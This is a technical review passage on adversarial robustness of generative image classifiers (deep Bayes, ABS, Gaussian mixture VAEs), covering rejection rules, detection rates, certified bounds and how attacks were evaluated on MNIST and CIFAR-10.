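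They also tried the offset softmax on ordinary convolutional networks, but it did not help with unrecognisable images, probably because a network's raw score for "1" does not measure how well a 1 would explain the whole image. An optimiser can push that score far above any fixed offset without making the image look like a 1.

### Three rules for refusing to answer

Li and colleagues proposed three rejection rules for deep Bayes:

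- Marginal detection rejects an image if $-\log p(x)$ is too high, meaning that the image is unlikely under all classes together.
- Logit detection rejects it if $-\log p(x, \hat{y})$ is too high, where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted label. ("Logits" are a network's raw scores before the softmax, and $\log p(x,y)$ takes their place in deep Bayes.)
- Divergence detection rejects it if its ten probabilities are unusual for the predicted label. For each digit, one averages the probabilities over the training images of that digit, then measures how far the new image's probabilities are from this average. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the measure, Li and colleagues call this KL detection.

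Each threshold has the form $\bar{d} + t\sigma_d$, where $\bar{d}$ and $\sigma_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of the measured quantity over the training images. Marginal detection uses one threshold for all images, whereas the other two rules use one for each predicted label. A larger $t$ means fewer false alarms but more missed attacks. In the experiments, Li and colleagues set the thresholds to reject 5% of clean training images.

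Marginal and logit detection are for images that fit no class, or at least not the predicted one. KL detection is mainly for images that fit several classes, since most training images have one class probability near 100% and an ambiguous image does not. KL detection can miss noise that happens to get 99% for one digit. It uses only the final probabilities, so it doesn't require a generative model.

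Marginal and logit detection use nearly the same quantity. The predicted label has the highest $p(x,y)$ of the ten, so $p(x)$, which is their sum, is at most ten times as large. Their logarithms therefore differ by at most $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, which is very little for log-likelihoods of whole images. The more important difference is probably that logit detection has a separate threshold for each digit. Ones are simple and tend to be easy to reconstruct, so a distorted 7 that the classifier labels as a 1 could have a likelihood that is normal for digits in general but unusually low for a 1.

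### Detection rates on digits and photographs

Li and colleagues measured what share of successful attacks each rule detected. The table gives the results for an attack that takes 40 gradient steps within a fixed $L_\infty$ distance. The ranges cover the four versions of deep Bayes. The photographs are the aeroplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes.

| Images | Largest change per pixel | Marginal | Logit | KL |
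|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 34–58% | 52–69% | 90–93% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 84–98% | 92–99% | 91–92% |
| Aeroplane or frog | 0.05 | 6–13% | 6–17% | 33–40% |
| Aeroplane or frog | 0.1 | 8–14% | 8–17% | 37–44% |
| Aeroplane or frog | 0.2 | 33–43% | 33–44% | 33–58% |

On MNIST, the likelihood rules detected most attacks that made large changes, and over 99% of those with a change of 0.4. They were much less reliable at 0.1, but attacks of that size also succeeded less often.

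On photographs, the likelihood rules detected only 8% to 17% of the successful attacks at a change of 0.1, not much more than the 5% of clean training images that they reject. At this distance, the attack cut the accuracy of three of the four versions to about a quarter or less, and a person could see the distortion. A cruder attack with a single gradient step was easier to detect (17% to 42% with logit detection).

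Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the pixel-by-pixel squared error, which models natural images poorly. Likelihood thresholds can also fail on photographs because a model can assign higher likelihoods to unrelated images than to those it was trained on.

KL detection did better than the likelihood rules on weak attacks, but its success depends on when the attacker stops. Li and colleagues also ran an attack that searches for the smallest $L_2$ change that makes the classifier choose the wrong class, and stops when that class is barely ahead. On MNIST, KL detection found 85% to 96% of the resulting examples, because the top two classes were nearly tied. At the attack setting that was hardest to detect by likelihood, logit detection found only 22% to 34%. Many of these digits looked ambiguous to people too. An attacker who required a larger lead for the wrong class would probably avoid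 KL detection more often, but would have to change the image more.

The KL rule also gave very different results on discriminative classifiers. One of these was a Bayesian neural network, which has random variation in its weights or units and so gives an estimate of uncertainty. On MNIST, the rule's detection rate for this network was 92% at a change of 0.1 but only 0.2% at 0.5. For the four generative versions, it was still 85% to 92% at 0.5. On the photographs at 0.1, however, the rule worked better for the discriminative classifiers than for the generative ones.

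### An attacker who knows about the detector

In all these tests, the attacker had full access to the classifier but did not know about the detector. This assumption favours the detector, since many earlier detectors failed against attacks designed to defeat them.

Li and colleagues dropped the assumption in an appendix. They gave the attacker two goals, to change the label and to keep the detection measure below its threshold, and varied the weight on the second. The attack also accounted for the random sampling of codes in deep Bayes. The table shows the results for GBZ, the version that predicts the label from the code, against logit detection on MNIST with changes of up to 0.2. The last column is calculated from the other two.

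| Attack | Accuracy | Successful attacks detected | Wrong and undetected, of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the detector and the sampling | 57.4% | 66.3% | 14% |
| Aware of the sampling only | 35.5% | 90.7% | 6% |
| Avoids detection, weight 0.1 | 44.6% | 69.9% | 17% |
| Avoids detection, weight 1 | 71.2% | 22.4% | 22% |
| Avoids detection, weight 10 | 90.5% | 11.5% | 8% |

Avoiding detection makes it harder to change the label, and vice versa. Li and colleagues conclude that the attack cannot break the classifier and the detector at the same time. This describes the trade-off correctly, but an attacker cares about the last column, the share of all images that the system mislabelled without raising an alarm. With a weight of 1, that share was 22%, compared with 14% for the unaware attacker. The highest figure for GBY, the other version whose decoder receives only the code, was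 also 22%. An attacker could do better by trying several weights on each image and keeping whichever result worked.

There was hardly any trade-off on the aeroplanes and frogs. Under the attack on logit detection at a change of 0.1, GBZ had an accuracy of 58.5% and a detection rate of 7.8%, so about 38% of the images were misclassified and undetected. GBY had an accuracy of 29.2% and a detection rate of 1.8%, so about 70% were misclassified and undetected. Changing the weight from 0.1 to 10,000 made almost no difference. Li and colleagues suspect that the attack kept finding the same "hole", a region near the real photographs where the model wrongly assigns a high likelihood.

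Li and colleagues attacked the rules one at a time, but a system could use all three together. For instance, KL detection still found 48% of the GBZ examples optimised against logit detection. However, they designed both the attack and the defence, so other attackers might do better than these figures suggest.

### Distance to the nearest generated image

*Safer Classification by Synthesis* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2017) describes the earlier classifier with one generator per class, which relied only on reconstruction error. For each class, the classifier searches for the generated image closest to the input in $L_2$ distance. It chooses the class with the smallest distance and uses that distance as its measure of confidence. If even the smallest distance is large, it rejects the input.

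Wang and colleagues tried two kinds of generator, VAEs and generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains its generator against a second network, which learns to distinguish generated images from real ones.

For their test, Wang and colleagues mixed MNIST digits with the 31,460 images left in Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, after they removed characters that looked like digits. Omniglot made up 76% of the mixture, and any digit label for an Omniglot character counted as an error. They then varied the confidence threshold and recorded the coverage, which is the share of images that received a label, and the risk, which is the error rate among those images. With a good measure of confidence, the risk should fall to zero as the threshold rises.

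For an ordinary convolutional network, the risk never fell below 6.1%. The network gave 5,644 images a confidence of exactly 1, to within the computer's precision, and 343 of them were Omniglot characters that no higher threshold could exclude. This is partly a rounding problem, and comparing the raw scores would break the ties, though not necessarily in the right order. For both generative classifiers, the risk fell to zero at low coverage.

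At higher coverage, the ordinary network had the lower risk because it was better at recognising digits. The GAN version labelled 97.81% of the MNIST test images correctly. The VAE version, which used the encoder's code instead of a search, reached 98.35%. Giving each image the label of its nearest neighbour in the training set gave 96.91%. Some errors occurred because a generator could sometimes imitate another digit, as when the GAN for eights produced a passable 5.

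Wang and colleagues got the best results when they used the generative model to decide whether to answer and the convolutional network to choose the label. At every level of coverage, this combination's risk was no higher than the network's own. This is good evidence that distance to the nearest generated image helps with unfamiliar characters, but nobody had altered those characters to deceive the system. Under attack, the combination would have the same weakness as MagNet and similar defences, because a discriminative network still determines the label.

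### Checking both the code and the reconstruction

Ghosh, Losalka and Black (2018), in *Resisting Adversarial Attacks Using Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, used a single encoder and decoder for all classes. Each class has its own centre in the space of latent codes, and an image gets the label of the centre nearest to its code. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - g(f(x) + \epsilon) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) - \mu_y \rVert^2,$$

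where $f$ is the encoder, $g$ the decoder, $\epsilon$ a little random noise, $\mu_y$ the centre for the correct label and $\lambda$ a weight. The first term rewards accurate reconstructions and the other pulls each code towards its centre.

The system rejects an image if its code is too far from the nearest centre or if the reconstruction is too far from the image. It is hard for an attacker to pass both checks. Suppose a small change to an image of a 2 moves its code to the centre for sixes. The code then looks normal, but the decoder produces a 6, which doesn't match the image. To pass both checks, the attacker needs a code near the centre for sixes that decodes to a 2.

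Ghosh and colleagues set the thresholds from training statistics, at roughly the equivalent of three standard deviations. They got the following results on clean test images (COIL-100 contains photographs of 100 objects).

| Dataset | Accuracy without rejection | Correct | Wrong | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.67% | 97.97% | 0.22% | 1.81% |
| SVHN house numbers | 95.06% | 92.80% | 4.58% | 2.62% |
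| COIL-100 | 99.89% | 98.40% | 0% | 1.60% |

Most of the rejected images would have received the right label. On MNIST, rejection removed 1.70 percentage points of correct answers and only 0.11 of wrong ones. On SVHN, it reduced errors only from 4.94% to 4.58% of the images. Unusual images can be easy to label, and rejecting them does little to prevent ordinary mistakes because the system can also mislabel images that are plausible under the model.

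The checks looked much stronger against attacks. When the attacker targeted only the encoder with a single gradient step on MNIST, the error rate peaked at 3.89% and then fell as larger changes led to more rejections. When stronger multi-step attacks targeted the encoder, the system rejected every adversarial example on all three datasets.

Ghosh and colleagues then gave the attacker the decoder and both thresholds. They took 100 images from each class of MNIST and SVHN and tried to get each image classified as each of the other nine classes. None of the 9,000 attempts per dataset produced an undetected error. They also optimised 100 images of noise towards each class, much as in the ABS test. The system rejected most of the results, and the few it accepted had become legitimate images of the target class.

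A success rate of exactly zero is suspicious, though, because a strong enough attack could always turn a 2 into a genuine 6, which would pass both checks. The attack may never have done this because it penalised large changes, but it may also have been bad at finding images that pass.

The system could also try to label a rejected image by searching for the code whose decoded picture best matches it, much as ABS does for every image. This gave the correct label for 97% of the rejected MNIST images attacked with a single gradient step at a change of 0.06, and 87% at 0.3. Running the search only on rejected images avoids most of the computation.

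In *DARCCC*, Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018) applied a similar reconstruction check to capsule networks, where each class has a group of units (a capsule) that represents the properties of an object of that class, such as its position and orientation. They trained the network to reconstruct the image from the correct class's capsule. At test time, they rejected an image if its $L_2$ distance from the winning capsule's reconstruction was too large.

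They found this very effective on three datasets, and it also worked quite well with ordinary convolutional networks trained to reconstruct their inputs. However, an attack that took the reconstruction error into account fooled the detector. To change the label as well, the attack typically had to make the image resemble the other class. This result is more believable than a perfect defence, and arguably good, since a person could notice such a change.

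### Likelihoods of a network's outputs instead of pixels

Xin Wang (2020), in *Reject Illegal Inputs with Generative Classifier Derived from Any Discriminative Classifier*, avoided the difficulty of modelling photographs by training a small generative classifier on something simpler, the raw class scores of an already trained discriminative network. The method, SDIM-logit, converts these scores into a short vector and models the vectors of each class with a normal distribution. It rejects an image if the vector's likelihood under the predicted class is below a threshold, such as the level that 99% of correctly classified training images of that class exceed.

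On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, with one of the two networks tested, this rejected 4.2% of clean test images and raised accuracy on the rest from 95.2% to 97.8%. It also rejected over 98% of SVHN images, which belong to none of the ten classes. On CIFAR-10 images with corruptions such as noise, the system rejected almost half of the images, and average accuracy rose from 72.4% without rejection to 93.5% on the rest.

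These results are far better than those of deep Bayes on aeroplanes and frogs, but the likelihood no longer measures whether the class explains the image. SDIM-logit receives only the network's raw scores. If an attacker finds a picture of a frog for which the network produces the same scores as for a typical aeroplane, SDIM-logit cannot tell them apart.

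## How large a change is guaranteed to be harmless

Experiments with attacks and rejection rules only cover attacks someone has thought of. For ABS, one can also calculate for each image a distance within which no change to the pixels alters the label.

### The guarantee in terms of two distances

Take an image of a 7. Let $a$ be its distance from its reconstruction by the decoder for sevens, and let $d$ be its distance from the nearest picture that any other decoder can produce. An attacker now changes the image by an $L_2$ distance of $\varepsilon$. By the triangle inequality, the altered image is at most $a + \varepsilon$ away from the old reconstruction and at least $d - \varepsilon$ away from every picture of another digit. If all codes had the same latent penalty, the class with the closest picture would win, so the label is safe as long as $a + \varepsilon < d - \varepsilon$, or

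$$\varepsilon < \frac{d - a}{2}.$$

With $a = 2$ and $d = 4$, every change shorter than 1 is harmless. After a change of 0.9, for example, the reconstruction of the 7 is at most 2.9 away from the changed image, and all pictures of other digits are at least 3.1 away from it.

The real score also penalises unusual codes. For the sevens, one can keep the code $z^*$ that was best for the original image, since a new search could only improve on it. For the other classes, Schott and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the nearest picture comes with the lowest possible penalty, that of a code at zero. The label is then safe as long as

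$$\frac{(a+\varepsilon)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\lVert z^*\rVert_2^2 < \frac{(d-\varepsilon)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Since $(d-\varepsilon)^2 - (a+\varepsilon)^2 = (d+a)(d-a-2\varepsilon)$, this simplifies to

$$\varepsilon < \frac{d-a}{2} - \frac{\sigma^2 \lVert z^*\rVert_2^2}{2(d+a)}.$$

If the right-hand side is negative, there is no guarantee. The table gives some invented cases with $\sigma = 0.5$. (Codes drawn from $p(z)$ have an average $\lVert z\rVert_2^2$ of 8.)

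| Image | $a$ | $d$ | $\lVert z^*\rVert_2^2$ | Equal penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear 7 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| A 7 in an unusual style | 2 | 4 | 24 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| A 7 that resembles a 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Noise, closest to 7 | 12 | 14 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The noise has the largest guarantee of the four. The guarantee only means that the label won't change, so it can be as large for a meaningless label as for a correct one.

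The formula that Schott and colleagues print for this bound has $d$ where the derivation gives $d^2$, subtracts the constant part of the latent penalty instead of adding it, and leaves out a factor of $2\sigma^2$. These differences are probably typing errors, because the two inequalities that the formula combines are correct apart from an unnecessary constant.

### Why the bound is pessimistic

In the earlier four-pixel example, the decoder for ones could reproduce the image exactly with a code of 5, so $d = 0$ and the formula gives no guarantee. But an attacker would have to darken the top-left pixel by 0.15, from 0.6 to 0.45, before the classifier chose 1. The bound is too low because it leaves out the heavy penalty for a code of 5.

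It also assumes that one change moves the image directly away from the reconstruction of the 7 and directly towards the nearest picture of another digit. Both can happen only if the image lies on the straight line between the two pictures. Schott and colleagues mention that considering the same change for both classes might give a tighter bound. For a single rival picture $G_c(z)$, the smallest change that makes the scores equal, with the code for the 7 held fixed, is

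$$\frac{\lVert x - G_c(z)\rVert_2^2 + \sigma^2\lVert z\rVert_2^2 - a^2 - \sigma^2\lVert z^*\rVert_2^2}{2\,\lVert G_y(z^*) - G_c(z)\rVert_2}.$$

The smallest value over all rival codes is a valid guarantee. In the four-pixel example it is about 0.137, close to the true 0.15.

### Limiting the change to each pixel

For an $L_\infty$ limit, one does the same calculation pixel by pixel. If every pixel may change by up to $\varepsilon$, the attacker can increase each pixel's error under the true class by $\varepsilon$ and reduce each error under another class by $\varepsilon$, though not below zero. The label is safe as long as

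$$\sum_i \big(|G_y(z^*)_i - x_i| + \varepsilon\big)^2 + \sigma^2\lVert z^*\rVert_2^2 < \min_{c \neq y,\, z} \sum_i \max\big(|G_c(z)_i - x_i| - \varepsilon,\; 0\big)^2.$$

This has no closed-form solution for $\varepsilon$, so one tries increasing values until the inequality fails.

The published version of this derivation has a more serious error. Where a pixel's reconstruction error is at most $\varepsilon$, Schott and colleagues use the change that removes the error, which is the best case for the true class instead of the worst. Their lower bound on the score after an attack is therefore higher than the score of the original image, which makes it invalid because an attacker can leave the image unchanged. If their code contained the same mistake, their $L_\infty$ figure is too high.

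### The bounds on MNIST

Schott and colleagues report a mean $L_2$ bound of 0.690 for ABS and 0.601 for Binary ABS on the MNIST test set. They also report a median $L_\infty$ bound of 0.06 but do not state which model it is for.

These distances are small. Ignoring the latent penalties, a bound of 0.69 means that the nearest picture of another digit is only about 1.4 further away than the image's own reconstruction. Turning one pixel from black to white is an $L_2$ change of 1, so for an image with an average bound, the guarantee doesn't cover even one flipped pixel. Spread evenly over all 784 pixels, a change of 0.69 is about 0.025 per pixel. The $L_\infty$ bound of 0.06 is a fifth of the 0.3 that attackers may use in the standard MNIST test. The real robustness may be much greater, since the smallest changes that fooled ABS in attacks had a median $L_2$ size of 2.3.

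The figure for Binary ABS is harder to interpret because the published derivation includes neither the rounding of pixels to 0 or 1 nor the class weights. Rounding can turn a change of 0.02 in a grey pixel, from 0.49 to 0.51, into a change of 1. If the class weights were equal, the derivation would give a valid bound for changes to the rounded image, but not directly for changes to the original.

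### An earlier guarantee based on slopes

Schott and colleagues compare their 0.690 with an earlier mean $L_2$ guarantee of 0.48 for a classifier with 99% accuracy. The earlier figure comes from *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017), which derives a guarantee for any classifier whose class scores are differentiable functions of the image.

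To change the label, an attacker has to eliminate the winning class's lead over some other class. The lead can't shrink faster than its steepest slope allows. Write $f_c(x) - f_j(x)$ for the lead over class $j$, and $s_j(R)$ for the steepest slope of this difference within a distance $R$ of the image. No change shorter than

$$\max_{R > 0}\; \min\left\{ \min_{j \neq c} \frac{f_c(x) - f_j(x)}{s_j(R)},\; R \right\}$$

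can alter the label. The guarantee can't exceed $R$, because the slope limit only holds within that distance, but a larger region may also contain steeper slopes. Suppose the lead is 3 and the slope is at most 4 within a distance of 0.5, at most 5 within 1 and at most 10 within 2. These regions give guarantees of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3, so the best of the three is 0.6.

Hein and Andriushchenko worked out slope limits for networks with one hidden layer and for kernel methods, which classify an image by its similarity to training images. In principle the technique works for deeper networks, but the computation grows rapidly with the number of layers. They also added a penalty on these slopes to the training objective, which made the guarantees larger. (Schott and colleagues describe this as adversarial training, but it is a different method.)

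Their slope limits are often much higher than the true slopes. This makes the guaranteed harmless change smaller than it could be, but the guarantee is still proven. The ABS figure, by contrast, can overstate how large a change is harmless.

### Why the ABS figure is not a certificate

The ABS bound requires the true value of $d$, the distance to the nearest picture that another decoder can produce from any code. A search may miss that picture, which would make the estimate of $d$ too large and so the guarantee too. With $a = 2$ and an estimated $d$ of 4, the guarantee for equal penalties is 1, but if the nearest picture is actually at 3.4, only changes below 0.7 are guaranteed to be harmless.

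Schott and colleagues acknowledge this assumption. They believe their estimates are very tight because the latent space is smooth and has only eight dimensions, and because they try many random codes before the gradient steps. These are good reasons to expect small errors in most cases. However, $d$ ignores the latent penalty, so the relevant codes may be far from zero, where random draws from $p(z)$ almost never land. The decoder also sees few such codes in training, so it is hard to know what images it produces from them.

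The reported uncertainty of ±0.005 measures how much the result varies across ten runs with different random seeds. It wouldn't reveal a picture that all ten runs missed, because they would all give the same wrong distance. A strict certificate would need a proof that no other code does better, for instance from a limit on how much the decoder's picture can change between the codes already tried.

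The proof also relies on the old code $z^*$ still explaining the altered image fairly well, but ABS starts a new search for every image and might not find that code again. The image's classification could then change even if the alteration is within the true bound. Adding $z^*$ to the starting codes would fix this in a test, but $z^*$ isn't available to a deployed classifier that receives only the altered image.

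### When the correct model is also robust

These bounds apply to one trained model, so we can't infer from them whether a perfect generative classifier would be robust. Javanmard and Mehrabi (2022), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, studied this question for two classes and images of the form $x = \varphi(Wz)$, where $z$ is a short code, $W$ a matrix and $\varphi$ an increasing function applied to each pixel. They compared the classifier that makes the fewest errors on ordinary images, which applies Bayes' rule to the true distribution, with the best possible classifier under attack.

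The result depends on the smallest singular value $s$ of $W$, which is the smallest factor by which $W$ stretches a step in the code. If $\varphi$ leaves the pixels unchanged, an $L_2$ change of $\varepsilon$ to the image shifts the code the classifier infers by at most $\varepsilon/s$. With $s = 10$, a change of 1.5 moves the code by at most 0.15, which matters little if codes within a class typically differ by about 1. Javanmard and Mehrabi proved that if $s$ grows fast enough as the number of pixels increases, the Bayes classifier also becomes optimal under attack.

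This condition is more plausible when many pixels depend on a short code. MNIST's 784-pixel images have an intrinsic dimension of about 14, according to estimates cited in the paper. In experiments with simple generative models fitted to MNIST, the Bayes classifier's error rate under attack converged to its error rate without an attack as the number of pixels grew relative to the length of the code.

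This gives some theoretical support for generative classification, but it depends on the classifier having the right distribution, and a VAE only approximates the distribution of its class. A simple underlying structure in the images doesn't make every classifier robust. For the same kind of data, Javanmard and Mehrabi also constructed a classifier whose error rate under attack stays above its ordinary error rate by a fixed amount.

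### Changing the model instead of the image

One can also keep the image fixed and ask how wrong the model's probabilities could be before the label would change. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness and uncertainty*, call this robustness quantification. They define the robustness of a prediction as the distance from the learned distribution to the nearest distribution that predicts another class.

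One way to define the distance is contamination, which replaces a share $t$ of the model's probability with an arbitrary distribution. The worst choice puts the entire share on this very image together with the runner-up class. If $\Delta = p(x, \hat{y}) - p(x, c)$ is the difference in joint probability between the predicted class and the runner-up, the label changes when $(1-t)\Delta = t$, so

$$t = \frac{\Delta}{1 + \Delta}.$$

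The table applies this to the invented likelihoods from the introduction to Bayes' rule, treating them as exact probabilities with equal priors.

| Image | $p(1 \mid x)$ | Robustness $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary 1 | 99% | 0.0049 |
| A 1 with a long top stroke | 56% | 0.0010 |
| Noise | 99% | $5 \times 10^{-13}$ |

The ordinary 1 and the noise have the same probability of being a 1, but a tiny error in the model would change the label of the noise. By contrast, the pixel-based guarantee could make noise look as safe as a clear digit. Detavernier and De Bock distinguish their measure from adversarial robustness because theirs applies to individual predictions. The ABS bound does too, so the more important difference is that the ABS bound concerns changes to the image, while their measure concerns changes to the model.

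They tested the measure on naive Bayes classifiers, generative classifiers that treat the features as independent within each class, using tables of discrete features such as medical or credit records. They rejected the least reliable predictions first and averaged the accuracy on the remaining cases over all rejection rates. On 11 of the 14 datasets in their main comparison, ranking predictions by ordinary uncertainty (the entropy of the class probabilities) worked better than ranking them by robustness to contamination of the whole distribution. A second version of the measure, which changes the probabilities of each feature separately, beat entropy on six of the 14. Combining this version with entropy gave the best or joint-best result on eight. The measure therefore seems to add some information, but it is not a clear improvement on its own.

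In *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) extended the method to other definitions of distance and to a generative version of random forests. For naive Bayes, the worst case is easy to find. One gives every observed feature its lowest allowed probability under the predicted class and its highest under the rival, then checks whether the predicted class is still more probable than the rival for every allowed choice of class frequencies.

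It is not obvious how to apply this to ABS, because VAEs with Gaussian pixel noise define probability densities. An arbitrary distribution can have unlimited density at a single image, so even the smallest contamination could change any label. It is simpler to check how wrong the class scores could be without changing the label. If each score is off by at most $u$, the label stays the same as long as $u$ is less than half the winner's lead. In the four-pixel example the lead was 5.25, so the 7 would still win if each score were off by up to 2.6.

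## Robustness measured under attack

Attacks give an upper limit on the robustness of ABS, whereas the proved bounds give a lower one. If an attack finds a change of size 2 that turns a 7 into a 1, the smallest such change is at most 2, but it could be 0.5. A robust accuracy of 80% therefore means only that the attacks someone has run failed on 80% of the images. A better attack can lower this figure, and only a proof can show that it won't fall further.

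Different attacks fail on different images, so a measure of robustness should use the smallest change that any attack found for each image. The table shows invented results for three images.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Smaller change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Second | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Third | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Median | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Either attack alone suggests a median distance of 3, but together they show that it is at most 2.

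For example, the measured robustness of the adversarially trained MNIST network fell sharply when it was tested with other attacks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry and co-workers argued that projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps within a fixed distance of the original image, is the strongest attack that uses only local gradient information. They reported that fooling their network took a median $L_2$ change of more than 5. Schott and colleagues measured a similar 4.8 with PGD, but the Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered the median to 1.4. A newer attack, from *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019), lowered it to 1.15.

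### Why missing gradients can make a classifier look safe

Most strong attacks follow the gradient of the classifier's error, so they fail if the gradient is zero or misleading. Rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 is enough to make the gradient zero. For example, brightnesses of 0.20 and 0.21 both round to 0, so a tiny change to the pixel has no effect. Raising the brightness to 0.5 still flips the pixel to 1, but an attack can't use the gradient to find that change.

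The latent search in ABS causes a similar problem, and Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this might give ABS an unfair advantage. The problem is probably less severe than they suggest, because one can in principle calculate how a score changes with the image once the search has found the best code.

Schott and colleagues estimated the gradients by changing one pixel at a time and measuring how the scores changed. Each image has 784 pixels, so one estimate takes at least 784 classifications, each with its own latent search. The random search can also add noise to the scores, which makes small differences unreliable. They tried several step sizes, but ABS is still harder to attack thoroughly than an ordinary network because it is slow, regardless of how well it recognises digits.

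Schott and colleagues also ran attacks that don't need the classifier's gradients. Decision-based attacks, such as the Boundary Attack, use only the final label, and transfer attacks use a substitute network. They also designed an attack specifically for analysis by synthesis (ABS), called Latent Descent, which moves the image towards what the decoder of another digit would produce.

### No variant wins in every distance

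The table combines the results of all these attacks on MNIST. Each entry gives the median size of the smallest change that fooled the classifier, followed by the robust accuracy at a limit of 12 pixels in $L_0$, 1.5 in $L_2$ or 0.3 in $L_\infty$. Images that a classifier mislabels without any attack count as needing a change of size zero.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | $L_0$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
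|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 9 / 19% | 1.1 / 8% | 0.08 / 0% |
| Ordinary network with rounded pixels | 98.5% | 11 / 38% | 0.9 / 3% | 0.34 / 64% |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 10 / 34% | 1.5 / 53% | 0.19 / 22% |
| Adversarial training (Madry) | 98.8% | 4 / 0% | 1.4 / 35% | 0.34 / 88% |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 36 / 82% | 1.3 / 39% | 0.44 / 77% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 22 / 78% | 2.3 / 80% | 0.23 / 8% |

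In their abstract, Schott and colleagues claim state-of-the-art robustness in $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$, but the claim relies on two different classifiers. ABS has a robust accuracy of 80% in $L_2$ but only 8% in $L_\infty$, while Binary ABS has 39% in $L_2$ and 77% in $L_\infty$. A real system would have to use one of them, and an attacker could choose whichever kind of change works best against it.

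One can therefore judge each classifier by its lowest score in any column. Binary ABS has 39%, the nearest-neighbour classifier 22%, ABS 8% and adversarial training 0%. An attacker who picks the best kind of change for each image separately could lower these scores further. The ranking also depends on the three limits, which may not be equally strict. Still, it is striking that simply comparing an image with stored training images beats ABS by this standard.

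The adversarially trained network was even easier to fool than the ordinary one in $L_0$, with a median of four changed pixels instead of nine, but somewhat harder to fool in $L_2$. Schott and colleagues first wrote that the changes needed to fool it were as small as for undefended networks in both distances. In the published abstract, they more accurately claim that it is less robust than undefended networks in $L_0$ and still highly susceptible in $L_2$.

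In $L_\infty$, the order of the two best classifiers depends on the limit on perturbation size. At 0.3, the limit that Madry and co-workers used in training, adversarial training has 88% accuracy and Binary ABS has 77%. But adversarial training has a median distance of 0.34, so it classifies fewer than half of the images correctly at 0.35, whereas Binary ABS has a median of 0.44. No classifier could have a median above 0.5, because a change of 0.5 per pixel can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

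### Rounding does most of the work in $L_\infty$

ABS does badly against $L_\infty$ attacks because it compares images by their squared error, summed over all pixels. A change of 0.3 in each of 784 pixels has an $L_2$ size of $0.3 \times \sqrt{784} = 8.4$, several times the median of 2.3 needed to fool ABS. The attacker can't make a black pixel darker or a white one brighter, but can still make changes with an $L_2$ size well above 2.3.

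Rounding removes most of these small changes. A black pixel raised to 0.3 rounds back to black, and a white pixel lowered to 0.7 rounds back to white. With a limit of 0.3, the attacker can flip only pixels whose original brightness is roughly between 0.2 and 0.8, and most MNIST pixels are almost completely black or white.

Rounding the pixels raised the ordinary network's robust accuracy in $L_\infty$ from 0% to 64%, only 13 percentage points below the 77% for Binary ABS. The comparison with Binary ABS isn't exact, because Schott and colleagues also trained the network on rounded images, whereas Binary ABS rounds them only at test time. So the 77% is fairly weak evidence that generative classification itself protects against $L_\infty$ attacks.

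Rounding helps the attacker in $L_2$. The attacker only has to raise a black pixel to 0.5, half the full change, for the classifier to receive a white pixel. With an $L_2$ limit of 1.5, the attacker can therefore flip nine black pixels, since $0.5 \times \sqrt{9} = 1.5$, but could turn only two fully white without rounding. This probably explains much of the gap between 80% for ABS and 39% for Binary ABS.

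The $L_0$ and $L_2$ results for Binary ABS also appear to conflict. Its median $L_2$ distance of 1.3 is enough to flip about seven pure black or white pixels, yet the $L_0$ attacks had to change a median of 36 pixels. Both results can be right if the $L_2$ attacks mostly flipped grey pixels, which takes much smaller changes. Otherwise, the $L_0$ attacks missed adversarial examples with far fewer changed pixels.

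Wiyatno and colleagues judge ABS's $L_\infty$ robustness very low and note that Binary ABS only works for greyscale images. Many greyscale images would also be a problem, because a large share of the pixels in a typical black-and-white photograph have intermediate brightness. Rounding would destroy detail, and many pixels would be close to the threshold.

### How strong were the attacks on ABS?

The next table breaks down the main $L_2$ results by attack, again as accuracy at a limit of 1.5. DeepFool is another gradient-based attack, which looks for a nearby point where the label changes.

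| Attack | What the attacker uses | Adversarial training | Binary ABS | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Exact gradients | 88% | – | – |
| PGD | Estimated gradients | 88% | 63% | 87% |
| DeepFool | Estimated gradients | 90% | 41% | 83% |
| Boundary Attack | Final label | 37% | 91% | 83% |
| Transfer attacks | A different network | 94% | 86% | 94% |
| Latent Descent | The structure of ABS | – | 97% | 85% |
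| All $L_2$ attacks together | | 35% | 39% | 80% |

No attack was strong against every model. The Boundary Attack was by far the most effective against adversarial training but one of the least effective against Binary ABS. If the evaluation had left out attacks that used estimated gradients, Binary ABS would have looked about as robust as ABS.

Very different attacks gave similar results against ABS, and together they only reduced its accuracy to 80%. This is some evidence that the figure is not just an artefact of one weak method. Schott and colleagues intended Latent Descent to be particularly effective against ABS, but the Boundary Attack and DeepFool both did slightly better. Against Binary ABS, Latent Descent was the weakest attack of all. Either knowing the structure of ABS gives an attacker little advantage, or Latent Descent didn't exploit it well. The second explanation seems more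 likely, at least for Binary ABS, because DeepFool succeeded so much more often.

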